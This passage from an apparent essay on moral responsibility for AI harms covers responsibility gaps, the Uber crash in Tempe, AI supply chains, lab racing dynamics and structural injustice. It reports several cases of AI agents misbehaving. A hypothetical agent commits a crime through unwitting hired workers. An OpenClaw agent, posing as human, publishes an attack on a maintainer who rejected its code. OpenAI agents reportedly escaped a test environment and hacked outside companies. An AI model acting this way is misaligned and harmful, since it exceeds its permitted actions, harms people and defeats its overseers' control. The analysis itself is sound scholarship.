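Someone can still be to blame despite these difficulties. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm back through reused components as a solvable technical problem. They also point out that as tools for finding errors improve, errors once excused as unavoidable can come to count as negligence. Their example is algorithmic discrimination, which many computer scientists treated as something developers ought to correct, although they could have dismissed it as inherent to machine learning.

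### The responsibility gap

The four barriers mostly hide people who are at fault. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias made a stronger claim, that with some machines there may be nobody to hide. He called this a responsibility gap, meaning a situation in which a machine causes harm and no one had the control or knowledge that blame requires. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is to blame for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and could have known how it would behave.
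2. A machine that learns can come to behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control.
3. The manufacturer and the operator are therefore not to blame for some of the harm it does.
4. The machine can't bear the blame either.

Society then has to choose between doing without such machines and accepting that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, applies the argument to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Suppose a user gives an agent a lawful goal, and the agent pursues it by committing a crime. It hires people through an online labour platform to do the physical work, and none of them knows what the whole job is for. The user didn't ask for a crime, the workers didn't know about one, and the developer couldn't have predicted this one. Krook notes that the platform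 RentAHuman already lets agents hire people, although some of the jobs are as small as delivering a drink.

Matthias's argument is weakest in the move from the second premise to the third. A developer who can't predict what a learning system will do on a given day may still know quite well what sort of thing can go wrong. Thompson's standard for executives requires only this more general knowledge. A company that releases an agent that can spend money, knowing that agents sometimes exceed their instructions, can't plausibly say that the resulting trouble was unimaginable. The responsibility gap then shrinks to harms of a kind that nobody could reasonably have expected, and that becomes harder to claim with each reported incident.

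This objection closes only part of the gap. Carelessly risking a harm is a different wrong from deliberately causing it, and usually a lesser one. If an AI agent does great harm after a fairly small lapse by its developer, there may be only a little blame to assign.

Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), denies that the gap exists. He thinks holding someone responsible is a flexible practice that includes several responses to harm and can extend to new technology. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that responsibility just means guilt, but a weaker reply to Matthias, because a bereaved family may get an explanation from the manufacturer and still be right that no one was at fault.

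Peter Königs, in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps to say exactly when they arise and why they would be so bad. The second part is harder to answer, because victims can receive compensation and regulators can order recalls even when no one is to blame. If we mainly want victims to be compensated and the harm to stop, a responsibility gap may not matter very much.

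Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), argue that people have been running several problems together. They distinguish gaps in:

- culpability, where nobody deserves blame
- moral accountability, where people can't explain to one another what they did and why
- public accountability, where officials can't explain their decisions to the public
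- active responsibility, where the people who should be preventing harm don't recognise that duty or can't fulfil it

These gaps have different causes, some of them organisational or legal, and they can occur even with machines that don't learn. Distinguishing them is useful because one can occur without the others. A city council that buys a secret scoring system may be unable to explain its decisions to residents, but it can still be blamed for choosing a system it couldn't explain. Many of the engineers and ethics staff who told researchers that they lacked the time or authority to act on their concerns were describing a gap in active responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want designers to keep systems, including the organisations around them, under meaningful human control. They reject the claims that the problem is insoluble or imaginary.

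### The crash in Tempe

In practice, people usually blame someone for a serious accident. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the blame often falls on the nearest human operator. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a collision.

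Elish shows how rules can produce this result in aviation. American regulators make the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does. They count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. Research has found that pilots pay less attention as automation increases and that people are bad at taking over in an emergency at the last moment. But if the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can be said to have failed.

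Operators don't get blamed after every accident. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to its software and manufacturer instead of the technicians who operated it. Elish notes that the public heard about these accidents only after months of investigation. She expects moral crumple zones to form mainly when an accident becomes big news before anyone knows much about the causes.

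The Uber crash of 2018 shows how hard it can be to say who is to blame. On the night of March 18, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent, but it was designed to leave the response to Vasquez. She was looking down, and looked up about a second before the car struck Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

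Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and she pleaded not guilty (DW, *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash*, 2020). She later pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment (LAist, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*), and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. "The defendant had one job and one job only," the prosecutor told the court. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

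Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. The county attorney's office that reviewed the case announced in 2019 that it had found no basis for criminal liability, but it didn't explain why.

The accident investigators gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. They also listed contributing causes at Uber's self-driving division, including poor assessment of risks and ineffective oversight of operators, and traced these to an "inadequate safety culture". The division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. It had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings unless somebody had reported a problem. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) reported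 that the chairman of the NTSB called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the organisation.

The NTSB criticised governments too. Arizona had no process for checking that a company's tests would be safe before allowing them, and it still hadn't created one when the report came out 20 months after the crash. The federal road safety regulator asked companies to assess their own safety but didn't require them to submit the results. The NTSB also counted Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as a contributing factor.

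Vasquez only partly fits Elish's description. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip, although her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Vasquez had some control, and it is fair to hold her responsible for not using it.

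It is much harder to see why she should be the only person to face a criminal penalty. Investigators described long lapses of attention as a typical effect of supervising an automated system. Uber had good reason to know this, because in the year before the crash it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, dismissed nine of them and retrained the rest. By Thompson's standard, managers who knew that this kind of lapse was likely can't be excused because they didn't foresee this one. So Tempe is not a good example of a responsibility gap. Vasquez's failure was on video, but several other people also had the knowledge and control that blame requires, and their decisions were spread over months and several departments.

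The division of labour between official bodies made this worse. The agency that looked most closely at Uber as an organisation doesn't assign blame, and American law bars the use of its reports in civil lawsuits for damages. This is sensible, because witnesses may speak more freely to investigators who aren't trying to punish anyone. But it meant the fullest account of the company's failings came from a body that could only make recommendations. Uber did make changes after the crash, including putting a second operator back in each car.

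### When several companies build one system

Even the Tempe car was the work of more than one company. It was a Volvo with automatic emergency braking that switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. In later simulations of 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, Volvo's braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Zwetsloot and Dafoe described engineers who feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look bad. Volvo and Uber told investigators that Volvo's system was switched off because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way of choosing between conflicting commands. Both explanations could be true, because Uber's own software was also designed not to brake hard just to soften an unavoidable crash. The technical explanation describes a problem that neither product had on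 its own.

Most AI products now depend on an AI supply chain, in which different organisations provide the data, models, computing, tools and applications for one system. A hospital might buy an application from a start-up that rents a language model from a large laboratory, which paid other firms for data. If the application gives dangerous advice, the laboratory can say that it makes a general-purpose model and never approved this use. The start-up can say that it didn't train the model, and the hospital that it bought the product in good faith. All of these statements may be accurate. Cooper and colleagues argue that blame is hard to assign because two duties are hard to separate. The maker of a component should say clearly what the component is fit for, and whoever builds it into something else should check that it suits the purpose.

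Software engineers learn to build modules that others can use without knowing what is inside. This helps them manage complexity, but it also trains them not to ask where their work ends up. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers about this way of working in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). The engineers often thought that the questions in responsible AI guidelines were outside their power or not their job, and they expected the person before or after them in the chain to deal with those questions.

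Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), add that companies often can't see far along the supply chain even if they want to. The three researchers call this limit an "accountability horizon". A company usually knows its own suppliers and customers, but may know nothing about its suppliers' suppliers or its customers' customers. A deployer can't easily explain a decision to a court if the explanation depends on a company it has never heard of.

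Cen, Gailmard and colleagues tried to chart these connections in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026). Starting from 36 major developers of AI models, they used automated searches and a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, dated from November 2022 to October 2026. The resulting network has about 9,700 organisations, or about 4,500 without those that appeared only once or twice. The relationships include supply, investment, ownership and partnership. Some are circular, as when one company invests in a second, which invests in a third, which invests in the first.

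The map doesn't show how many companies contribute to any one product. It leaves out private deals and is most complete around the large developers the search began with. Still, Cen and colleagues describe an industry in which a few organisations at the top of the supply chain control much of the money, computing power and other resources, while uses and risks multiply at the bottom. That weakens the idea that a long supply chain leaves nobody in control. The company that trained a model and set the terms of access has quite a lot of control over it, even though a start-up that rents the model may have little.

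### Can an arrangement make accountability impossible?

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable, "regardless of effort". They think most of the writers discussed so far are too hopeful in treating these difficulties as obstacles that better rules, records and institutions could reduce. They reason that being accountable is a status, like being a company director, which institutions give to those they expect to be capable of justifying their conduct and facing the consequences. On this view, if nobody in an arrangement meets those conditions, nobody in it can be accountable.

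They analysed 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, which they had conducted for a broader project, to find out what such arrangements look like. From these they drew up 20 conditions. Some are familiar, such as responsibility spread across a supply chain, opaque models and the pursuit of profit. Others have had less attention. For example, oversight can decay as developers move on and a model changes, and the person formally in charge may have no power to intervene. Two conditions came up only in the interviews: people building AI systems often didn't know about the standards that applied to them, and some interviewees asserted that an AI system can't be punished without giving a legal or philosophical reason.

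Nguyen and colleagues then turned the conditions into 20 questions and applied them to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can carry out long tasks with very little human involvement. They found 17 of the 20 features they asked about. Hundreds of people have contributed to OpenClaw's code, no one is designated to answer for it, and its licence disclaims all liability.

Their main example is an incident from early 2026. An OpenClaw agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a popular Python programming library, and a maintainer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on him. It had accounts and a blog that made it look human, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person operating it. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly in discussions that linked to the agent's blog instead of his account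 of the incident.

The figure of 17 sounds worse than it is. Three of the questions are whether the system is a legal person, whether it has the characteristics of a natural person, and whether it can understand, experience or learn from consequences. Nguyen and colleagues treat the lack of these capacities as a general feature of AI systems, so those three conditions should apply to almost any system. The count also weights minor and serious conditions equally. Nguyen and colleagues relied on three public sources, and they acknowledge that they chose an unusually autonomous system, which may partly explain the high score.

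A bigger problem is that they concede most of what their opponents would want. Their considered claim is that "no effort within a persisting configuration can achieve accountability", and they accept that accountability can become possible if the arrangement changes. They rank the conditions by how much would have to change. A company can deal with confusion among its staff by allocating responsibilities clearly. Governments could set penalties larger than the profits from breaking the rules, though the companies that benefit would resist. So accountability is impossible only while the arrangement stays the same. They criticise Cooper and colleagues for treating the barriers as removable, but the new standards, audits and institutions that Cooper and colleagues asked for are changes to the arrangement.

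No reform can remove the conditions at the far end of their scale, because an AI system can't experience punishment or remorse. The machine therefore can't be held to account, as Nissenbaum had already argued with her example of the bullet, but people can still be held to account for it. One of their interviewees compared this to suing the owner of a dog that bites you. Nguyen and colleagues agree that the law could make people liable whether or not they were at fault, but they call this relocating accountability rather than restoring it. That distinction matters if accountability must include blame, but in Bovens's sense it requires only that someone can be made to explain and may face consequences.

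The checklist may be more useful than the theory because it can prompt an organisation to ask, before any harm occurs, who would answer for a system and whether that person could stop it. In the OpenClaw case, the first question went unanswered because nothing publicly connected the agent to its operator. But somebody had set the agent running and, by Nguyen and colleagues' own account, could have prevented what it did.

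## How can AI do harm when nobody does anything wrong?

Several people at Uber could have prevented the crash in Tempe. For other harms there may be no such person, because many people each did something acceptable and the combined effect was harmful. But it is easy to blame "structure" when a cause is hard to find, so it helps to follow a few cases step by step.

### A forecast that moves a market

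Schim van der Loeff and colleagues imagine an AI service that predicts how climate change will affect harvests. It forecasts that in five years maize yields will fall by 20% in a region that grows 10% of the world's maize. The forecast is accurate and gives governments time to prepare for a shortage.

They don't say how far the price would rise, but we can estimate it roughly. A 20% loss in a region with 10% of production removes 2% of world supply. The effect on the price depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers react to prices. Suppose, for illustration, that it is -0.2, so a 1% rise in price makes people buy 0.2% less. If farmers elsewhere grow no more than before, the price must rise by about 10% to reduce maize purchases by 2%. With an elasticity of -0.5, a rise of 4% would be enough.

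The AI has not caused any of this yet, because the bad harvest would push the price up even if nobody had predicted it. The forecast changes the outcome when people react to it. Growers and traders who expect maize prices to rise have a reason to hold some back. If they withhold another 2% of supply, the same arithmetic gives a price rise of about 20%. Exporting countries may then ban exports to protect their own consumers, as some large maize exporters did in 2008, which makes things worse for countries that depend on imports. The roughly 820 million people who already lacked secure access to food would suffer most. Yet the forecaster told the truth, the growers waited for a better price, and the governments were trying to feed their own citizens.

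The example is weakest in assuming a five-year warning. Storing maize for that long is expensive, and farmers elsewhere would have time to plant more, so an early warning might well lead to a smaller price rise than a surprise would. Hoarding is much more plausible with only a few months' warning. Schim van der Loeff and colleagues note that speculation, biofuel production and low reserves did more to cause the 2008 food crisis than the climate did. This supports their view that food security depends on politics and markets, but it also suggests that a forecast would be one influence among many.

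One proposal is for a forecasting service to share its predictions only with appropriate recipients, under conditions, and to work with the bodies that monitor food prices. But restricting access can also harm people. Critics of commercial climate services already worry that those who can pay will protect themselves, or even profit, while others suffer. A more accurate model wouldn't settle whether to publish. Larger grain reserves would help whether or not the predictions are published, but the forecasting company doesn't control those reserves.

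### Two labs in a race

Competition can also turn reasonable decisions into a bad result. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then working at OpenAI, explain how in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Companies normally have reason to make safe products because customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. Askell and colleagues think these incentives are weaker in AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and sometimes the developer can't either. Much of the harm also falls on outsiders, such as a defendant whom a court's risk-scoring software misjudges. Economists call this a market failure, because the company that causes the harm doesn't pay for all of it and so spends too little on preventing it.

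Racing makes this worse. If the first company to release a product gets the largest reward, every extra month of testing increases the risk of losing that reward. A simple game illustrates this with two labs that can each be careful or rush. The numbers are invented and show how good each outcome is, first for Lab A and then for Lab B.

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
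| **Lab A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Lab B is careful, Lab A gets a payoff of 3 by being careful and 4 by rushing. If Lab B rushes, Lab A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by rushing. Rushing is better by 1 in both cases, and Lab B faces the same choice. So in this prisoner's dilemma, both labs rush and get 1 each, although both would prefer the outcome in which both are careful and get 3 each.

With these numbers, trust doesn't help, because Lab A gains by rushing even if it is certain that Lab B will be careful. But if a lab that rushes alone got only 2, Lab A should be careful whenever it thinks Lab B is more than 50% likely to be careful. Askell and colleagues count trust among five factors that make cooperation easier. The other four concern the payoffs: how much labs gain if all are careful, how much they lose if all rush, what a lab loses by being careful alone, and what it gains by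 rushing alone.

A regulator can change the payoffs by penalizing labs that rush. With a penalty of 1.5, a lab that rushes earns 2.5 against a careful rival and -0.5 against one that rushes. A careful lab still earns 3 and 0, so being careful is now better in both cases. Any expected penalty above 1 has this effect, so if the regulator catches only one in four labs that rush, the fine has to be more than 4. Askell and colleagues think something like this is the most plausible reason why drug companies, which also gain from speed, haven't raced to the bottom on safety. Regulation, liability and customers make those companies bear more of the cost of failure.

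The game may make AI competition look worse than it is. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first isn't always an advantage, because later entrants can learn from the leader's research and face clearer rules. They say their paper analyzes the more pessimistic scenarios. Real labs also compete over many rounds, which gives each a reason to build trust and avoid retaliation.

More recent evidence confirms that the pressure exists but gives little indication of its size. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, warns that a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. It adds that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. When somebody uses AI to make fake intimate images, for example, the victim bears much of the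 harm. But the review doesn't estimate how much testing companies have skipped because of competition. It also reports that 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a simple race to the bottom. However, it found little evidence on how well voluntary measures work in the long run.

Some people inside the labs seem to think they are in a game like this one. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that employees, including senior executives, had asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. We would expect this from people who prefer the careful outcome and doubt they can reach it alone. However, a lab can stop without waiting for its rivals, at least after a bad scare. Axios' *AI labs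 face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training.

### Would a more scrupulous leader help?

Suppose Lab A appoints a chief executive who finds rushing so wrong that it lowers the value of rushing to her by more than 1. She will be careful whatever Lab B does, and her lab's products will become safer. But Lab B still does better by rushing, and it now gets 4 instead of 1 while her lab gets 0. If her investors care mainly about those payoffs, she may soon lose her job. She might do more good by using her position to argue for a penalty for rushing that applies to both labs.

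*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs competing for a commercial prize, where a catastrophe caused by any one of them would ruin all three. Each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, because the other two bear the rest, and it improves its chance of the prize by arriving early. By the paper's rough estimate, a racing lab therefore accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the danger by 33 times as much as the labs would require if they decided together.

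At the start, each of the three labs spends half its computing power on making its models more capable, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab cuts that share almost to zero, its rivals reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability falls to 57%. If the same limit applied to all three, the probability would fall to 6%. One lab's restraint therefore achieves about 27% of the reduction that a common limit would. This is a strong argument against relying on one good leader, but lowering the probability of catastrophe by 18 percentage points would still be an extraordinary achievement for one company.

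These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real danger. The 75% starting risk comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and with a starting risk of 25% the difference between racing and a common limit is much smaller. A more basic limitation is that Gan set the strength of competition so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The model can therefore be used to work out what follows if competition drives the labs, but it isn't evidence that it does.

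*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence on how people behave in a race. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and brought a larger immediate payoff, but it raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying the race. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the results supported neither prediction.

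In further exploratory analyses, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was weaker and statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. If real executives behave this way, replacing a bold one with a cautious one may change less than we would hope, because the rival's last move would still influence the newcomer. Character may still have mattered, since people who began with an unsafe choice were more likely to make unsafe choices later. Every pair competed under the same rules, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without a race. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI company's risks fall on other people too.

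### A fair loan and a wider gap

An algorithm can also do harm by treating people equally when their circumstances are unequal. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young called the general problem structural injustice, which exists when large groups face domination or deprivation because many people and institutions pursue their own goals, mostly within accepted rules.

Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, applies this idea to an imaginary low-paid single mother called Mandy. A technology company's expansion has driven up housing costs in her city, and her landlord evicts her so he can renovate and charge more. She applies for a loan from a bank whose algorithm, built with the company's help, passes a test called equality of opportunity. In lending, this usually means that among people who would repay, the algorithm approves the same share of each group.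 Mandy gets the maximum loan, but her rent is still too high for her wages, so the "fair" decision will probably leave her in debt and worse off.

Mandy's story shows how this could happen, but not how often, and it depends on a loan that she probably can't repay. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (Zhang and Hosoi, 2024) describes the mechanism more precisely, using a mathematical model of mortgage lending. In the model, everyone has some probability of paying on time. Borrowers who pay on time become more financially secure, which raises that probability for their next loan. Borrowers who pay late become less secure, and people who don't get a loan stay as they were.

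This example applies their formula to invented numbers. People in a richer group each have a 90% chance of paying on time, and people in a poorer group have a 70% chance. Paying on time raises a person's future chance by 5 percentage points, and paying late lowers it by 15. If the bank approves everyone, it approves the same share of each group and the same share of those in each group who will repay, so it passes both common fairness tests. In the richer group, 90 people out of 100 rise to 95% and 10 fall to 75%, for an average of 93%. In the poorer group, 70 rise to 75% and 30 fall to 55%, for an average of 69%. The poorer group is worse off than before, and the gap between the groups has grown from 20 points to 24.

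| What the bank does | Richer group | Poorer group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any loans | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Approves everyone | 93% | 69% | 24 points |
| Approves only people above 75% | 93% | 70% | 23 points |
| Approves nobody | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Approves everyone, but a late payment costs 5 points instead of 15 | 94% | 72% | 22 points |

With the original penalty, the bank can't help the poorer group by moving its cut-off. It can stop the gap from growing only by refusing the richer group too, which helps nobody. Zhang and Hosoi prove more generally that no single cut-off can shrink the gap if the richer group has the advantage at every level of risk and nobody reaches 0% or 100%. A milder penalty for late payment does help the poorer group, but in this example the gap still grows a little. Narrowing it would take relief for the poorer group alone. Zhang and Hosoi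 suggest ways to soften the penalty, such as reducing the damage that one late payment does to a credit score or letting more borrowers suspend payments in a crisis.

Zhang and Hosoi also tried the model on real data, estimating the risk of late payment for Black and White people who applied for mortgages in Massachusetts in 2021. White applicants had the advantage at every level of risk, as the proof requires. But the estimates used only a few financial details, and the simulation reconsidered every applicant at each step, which banks don't do. When the penalty for paying late was smaller than the reward for paying on time, both groups eventually became reliable payers without any intervention. The result therefore depends on how badly a late payment hurts people, and Zhang and Hosoi acknowledge that mortgage lenders tend to be fairly lenient about late payments.

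The bank in this example may have done nothing wrong, but many people did wrong before the algorithm existed, and they helped create the gap the bank started with. Zhang and Hosoi trace American housing inequality partly to segregation and to redlining, the practice of denying mortgages in Black neighbourhoods.

### Who made the rules?

Somebody did choose each of these rules. A legislature allowed the export ban, lenders and credit agencies decided how to penalize late payments, and a government decided not to fine labs for rushing. This is good news, because people can change these rules. But choosing a rule isn't the same as choosing its results. Officials who approved a credit-scoring rule decades ago may have had no idea that it would one day widen a gap between groups. They become harder to defend once they know about the effect, could change the rule without undue burden, and leave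 it alone.

Kasirzadeh's example also shows how easily a structural explanation can excuse a powerful company. She describes Mandy's situation as the sum of "(arguably) non-blameworthy actions", yet she attributes it to a "supremely powerful" company, along with the mayor and the city council, and calls the company's effect on living conditions the key cause. If that is right, there is an identifiable actor, even if it broke no law. The structural explanation fits the landlords better, because each charges roughly what the others do and none could bring rents down alone.

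Balch (2024), in *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust*, argues that economic power, held mainly by the big technology companies, dominates how society develops and uses algorithms. These companies fund research, own the most powerful hardware and lobby for looser regulation. Balch describes who influences whom but doesn't measure how much lobbying has shaped any particular rule. Still, the argument shows a limitation of the two-lab game, which treats the payoffs as fixed. A lab that lobbies against a penalty for rushing is helping to set the payoffs, so it can't plausibly say later that they left it no choice.

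### Telling a structural cause from negligence

Structural claims are also hard to test. If every accident at a competitive company counts as proof that competition causes accidents, the claim explains nothing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competition doesn't always reduce safety, because liability and the commercial benefits of reliability can encourage it, and that researchers need to establish competition's effects in each setting. Expert opinion can't replace that research. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, one participant expected the pressures familiar from the car and chemical industries to be stronger in AI. This informed guess may be right, but it doesn't show what caused any particular failure.

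Negligence means failing to take the care that a reasonable person or organisation would have taken in the same position, so a sensible first step is to compare organisations under similar pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test involves imagining a better-behaved agent, but sometimes real ones are available. Suppose investigators knew how long each lab tested each of its models and when its rivals were about to launch. If most labs cut their testing when a rival was about to launch and restored it when the pressure eased, competition would be a likely cause. If one lab cut its testing while others in the same position did not, the explanation would probably lie inside that lab.

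This comparison can't clear everybody, because a whole industry can be negligent. Investigators would also need to know how much time and money the missing precaution would have taken. A lab that skipped a cheap two-day test can't blame the market, even if all its rivals skipped it too. If proper testing would have taken six months and lost the lab most of its customers, competitive pressure explains much more. After the Uber crash, the company put a second operator back in each test car while it still had competitors. This suggests it could have afforded one before, although the crash had given it a new reason to spend the money.

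Another approach is to change one part of the system and see whether the harm changes. If the gap between groups grows just as fast after a bank adopts a more accurate model, but more slowly after the bank softens its late-payment penalty, the penalty explains the gap better than the model does. The maize case is harder because nobody should experiment with food prices. Researchers could instead look at past crop forecasts and check whether prices and stockpiles moved just after publication, before the harvest changed. If they didn't move, the forecast probably wasn't the cause, even if the hoarding explanation sounds plausible.

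## Who must act if no one is to blame?

If an investigation into a harmful AI system finds no negligence, the harm will still continue unless somebody changes something, so we need a way to decide who should. People often have to put right things that weren't their fault. In *AI and Structural Injustice*, Himmelreich and Lim give the example of someone who accidentally spills water on your laptop. You have no reason to blame them, but they should still pay for the repair. Himmelreich and Lim call this kind of duty, which doesn't depend on blame, substantive responsibility.

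The laptop is an easy case because one person knocked over the glass. Philosophers who write about AI and structural injustice usually start from Iris Marion Young's question of what people owe when thousands or millions of them each contribute a little to an injustice and nobody can say who caused which part.

### Young's two models

*Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) uses the example of sweatshops in the clothing industry. Most of the workers are women, some only 13 or 14 years old. They typically work 10 to 16 hours a day in peak season, often for less than the legal minimum wage. The big retailers rarely own the factories. The American department store J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. Factory owners say that competitors would undercut them if they paid more. Governments of poor countries have a similar excuse, because they compete for investment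 by keeping taxes low and regulation light.

Young calls the usual way of assigning responsibility the liability model. Under this model, an agent is responsible for a harm if they helped cause it, acted voluntarily and knew enough about the situation. A company can count as a single agent. Strict liability drops the requirement of fault, for example when one person's property accidentally damages another's. Young wants to keep this model. She thinks factory owners who break labour law deserve punishment, and states that let them get away with it deserve blame.

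Young objects that using the liability model means treating the normal state of affairs as acceptable and looking for whoever departed from it. With sweatshops, the normal state of affairs is a large part of the problem. She calls this structural injustice. Her full definition requires both that large groups face domination or lack the means to develop and use their abilities, and that the same arrangements give other people power over them or abundant resources.

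For such cases Young adds a social connection model, in which everyone whose actions contribute to the unjust process has a responsibility to help change it. It differs from the liability model in five ways:

- **It doesn't single out culprits.** Convicting a thug who beats workers doesn't release the brand that sells the clothes, or the shopper who buys them.
- **It judges background conditions.** These include practices that most people take for granted, such as spending more on advertising than on safe factories.
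- **It looks mainly forward.** If activists get one sweatshop closed, two more may open elsewhere, so the aim is to change the process.
- **The responsibility is shared.** Each person has a part of it, although nobody can measure that part.
- **People can meet it only by acting together.** One shopper's boycott won't change a factory, but an organised campaign might.

Young also avoids blame for the practical reason that people who feel accused tend to get defensive and point to someone else, which is easy when many others are involved. This is plausible, but she gives little evidence for it, and companies may react differently from individuals. Outside pressure, after all, was a main reason Silicon Valley companies created jobs for ethics owners.

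### Who has to do the most?

People can share a responsibility unequally. In 2005 Young named power as one reason for some to do more than others and left the other reasons for later. She returned to the question in *Responsibility for Justice*, which was unfinished when she died in 2006. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thought that what we can ask of people depends on four things: their power over the problem, their privilege, which affects how easily they can change their habits, their own interest in change, and their collective ability, meaning how well they can organise with others.

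The American health algorithm judged patients' needs by past spending, and hospitals used it to choose patients for special treatment programmes. Himmelreich and Lim suggest several causes for the lower spending on Black patients that no single person controls. In many places they live further from medical services, doctors may respond less to them because of common stereotypes, and Black Americans trust the medical system less than other groups do. Young didn't write about this case, but her four grounds might apply to it as follows.

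| | Power | Privilege | Interest in change | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineer at the software company** | Can test other measures of need, but can't withdraw the product | Good pay and fairly easy to find other work | Mostly professional pride | Colleagues and professional societies |
| **Chief executive of that company** | Can replace the measure and pay for testing | Profits from sales and can afford to lose some | The company's reputation | Industry bodies |
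| **Hospital company that buys the software** | Can refuse to use it or check it on its own patients | Saves staff time by using it | Wants to treat the right patients, but also to control costs | Other hospitals that buy the same product |
| **Regulator** | Can set a standard for every seller | Gains little from the present arrangement | Its public duty | Can bring sellers, hospitals and patients together |
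| **Patient whom the algorithm passes over** | Very little alone | None, and may be too ill to do much | The strongest of the five | Patient groups and civil rights organisations |

The chief executive and the regulator have the heaviest duties. The chief executive can fix one product, while the regulator can require every seller to show that its measure of need works equally well for different groups. The hospital company can investigate why its Black patients receive less care, which nobody at the software company can do. The engineer can compare the measures and report the result, although she may need her colleagues' support before anyone acts on it.

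Young gave victims a share of responsibility, without blaming them, because she thought they often know things that reformers don't. She cited research suggesting that factory monitoring run by employers often fails when it leaves out the workers. Likewise, the patient may know that her doctor keeps dismissing her symptoms, which a spending record can't show. It still seems unfair to give her any duty, and Young knew that telling victims they are responsible usually excuses other people. She also accepted that victims often can't do their part unless more privileged people support them.

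She offers no formula for combining the four grounds, which are different kinds of reasons. Power concerns who can make a difference, while privilege also concerns whom it is fair to ask. An underpaid official at the regulator may have a lot of power but little privilege, and the reverse may be true of a rich shareholder in the software company.

### What if people keep doing nothing?

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum raises an objection in her foreword to Young's book. Suppose the chief executive learns that her algorithm is biased and that she could help to correct it. At first she may not be to blame. But if she still hasn't done anything five years later, Nussbaum argues that the executive is guilty of not having met her responsibility. If Young denies this, people can neglect their duties indefinitely, because they can always be told to act in the future but never blamed for having failed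 to act.

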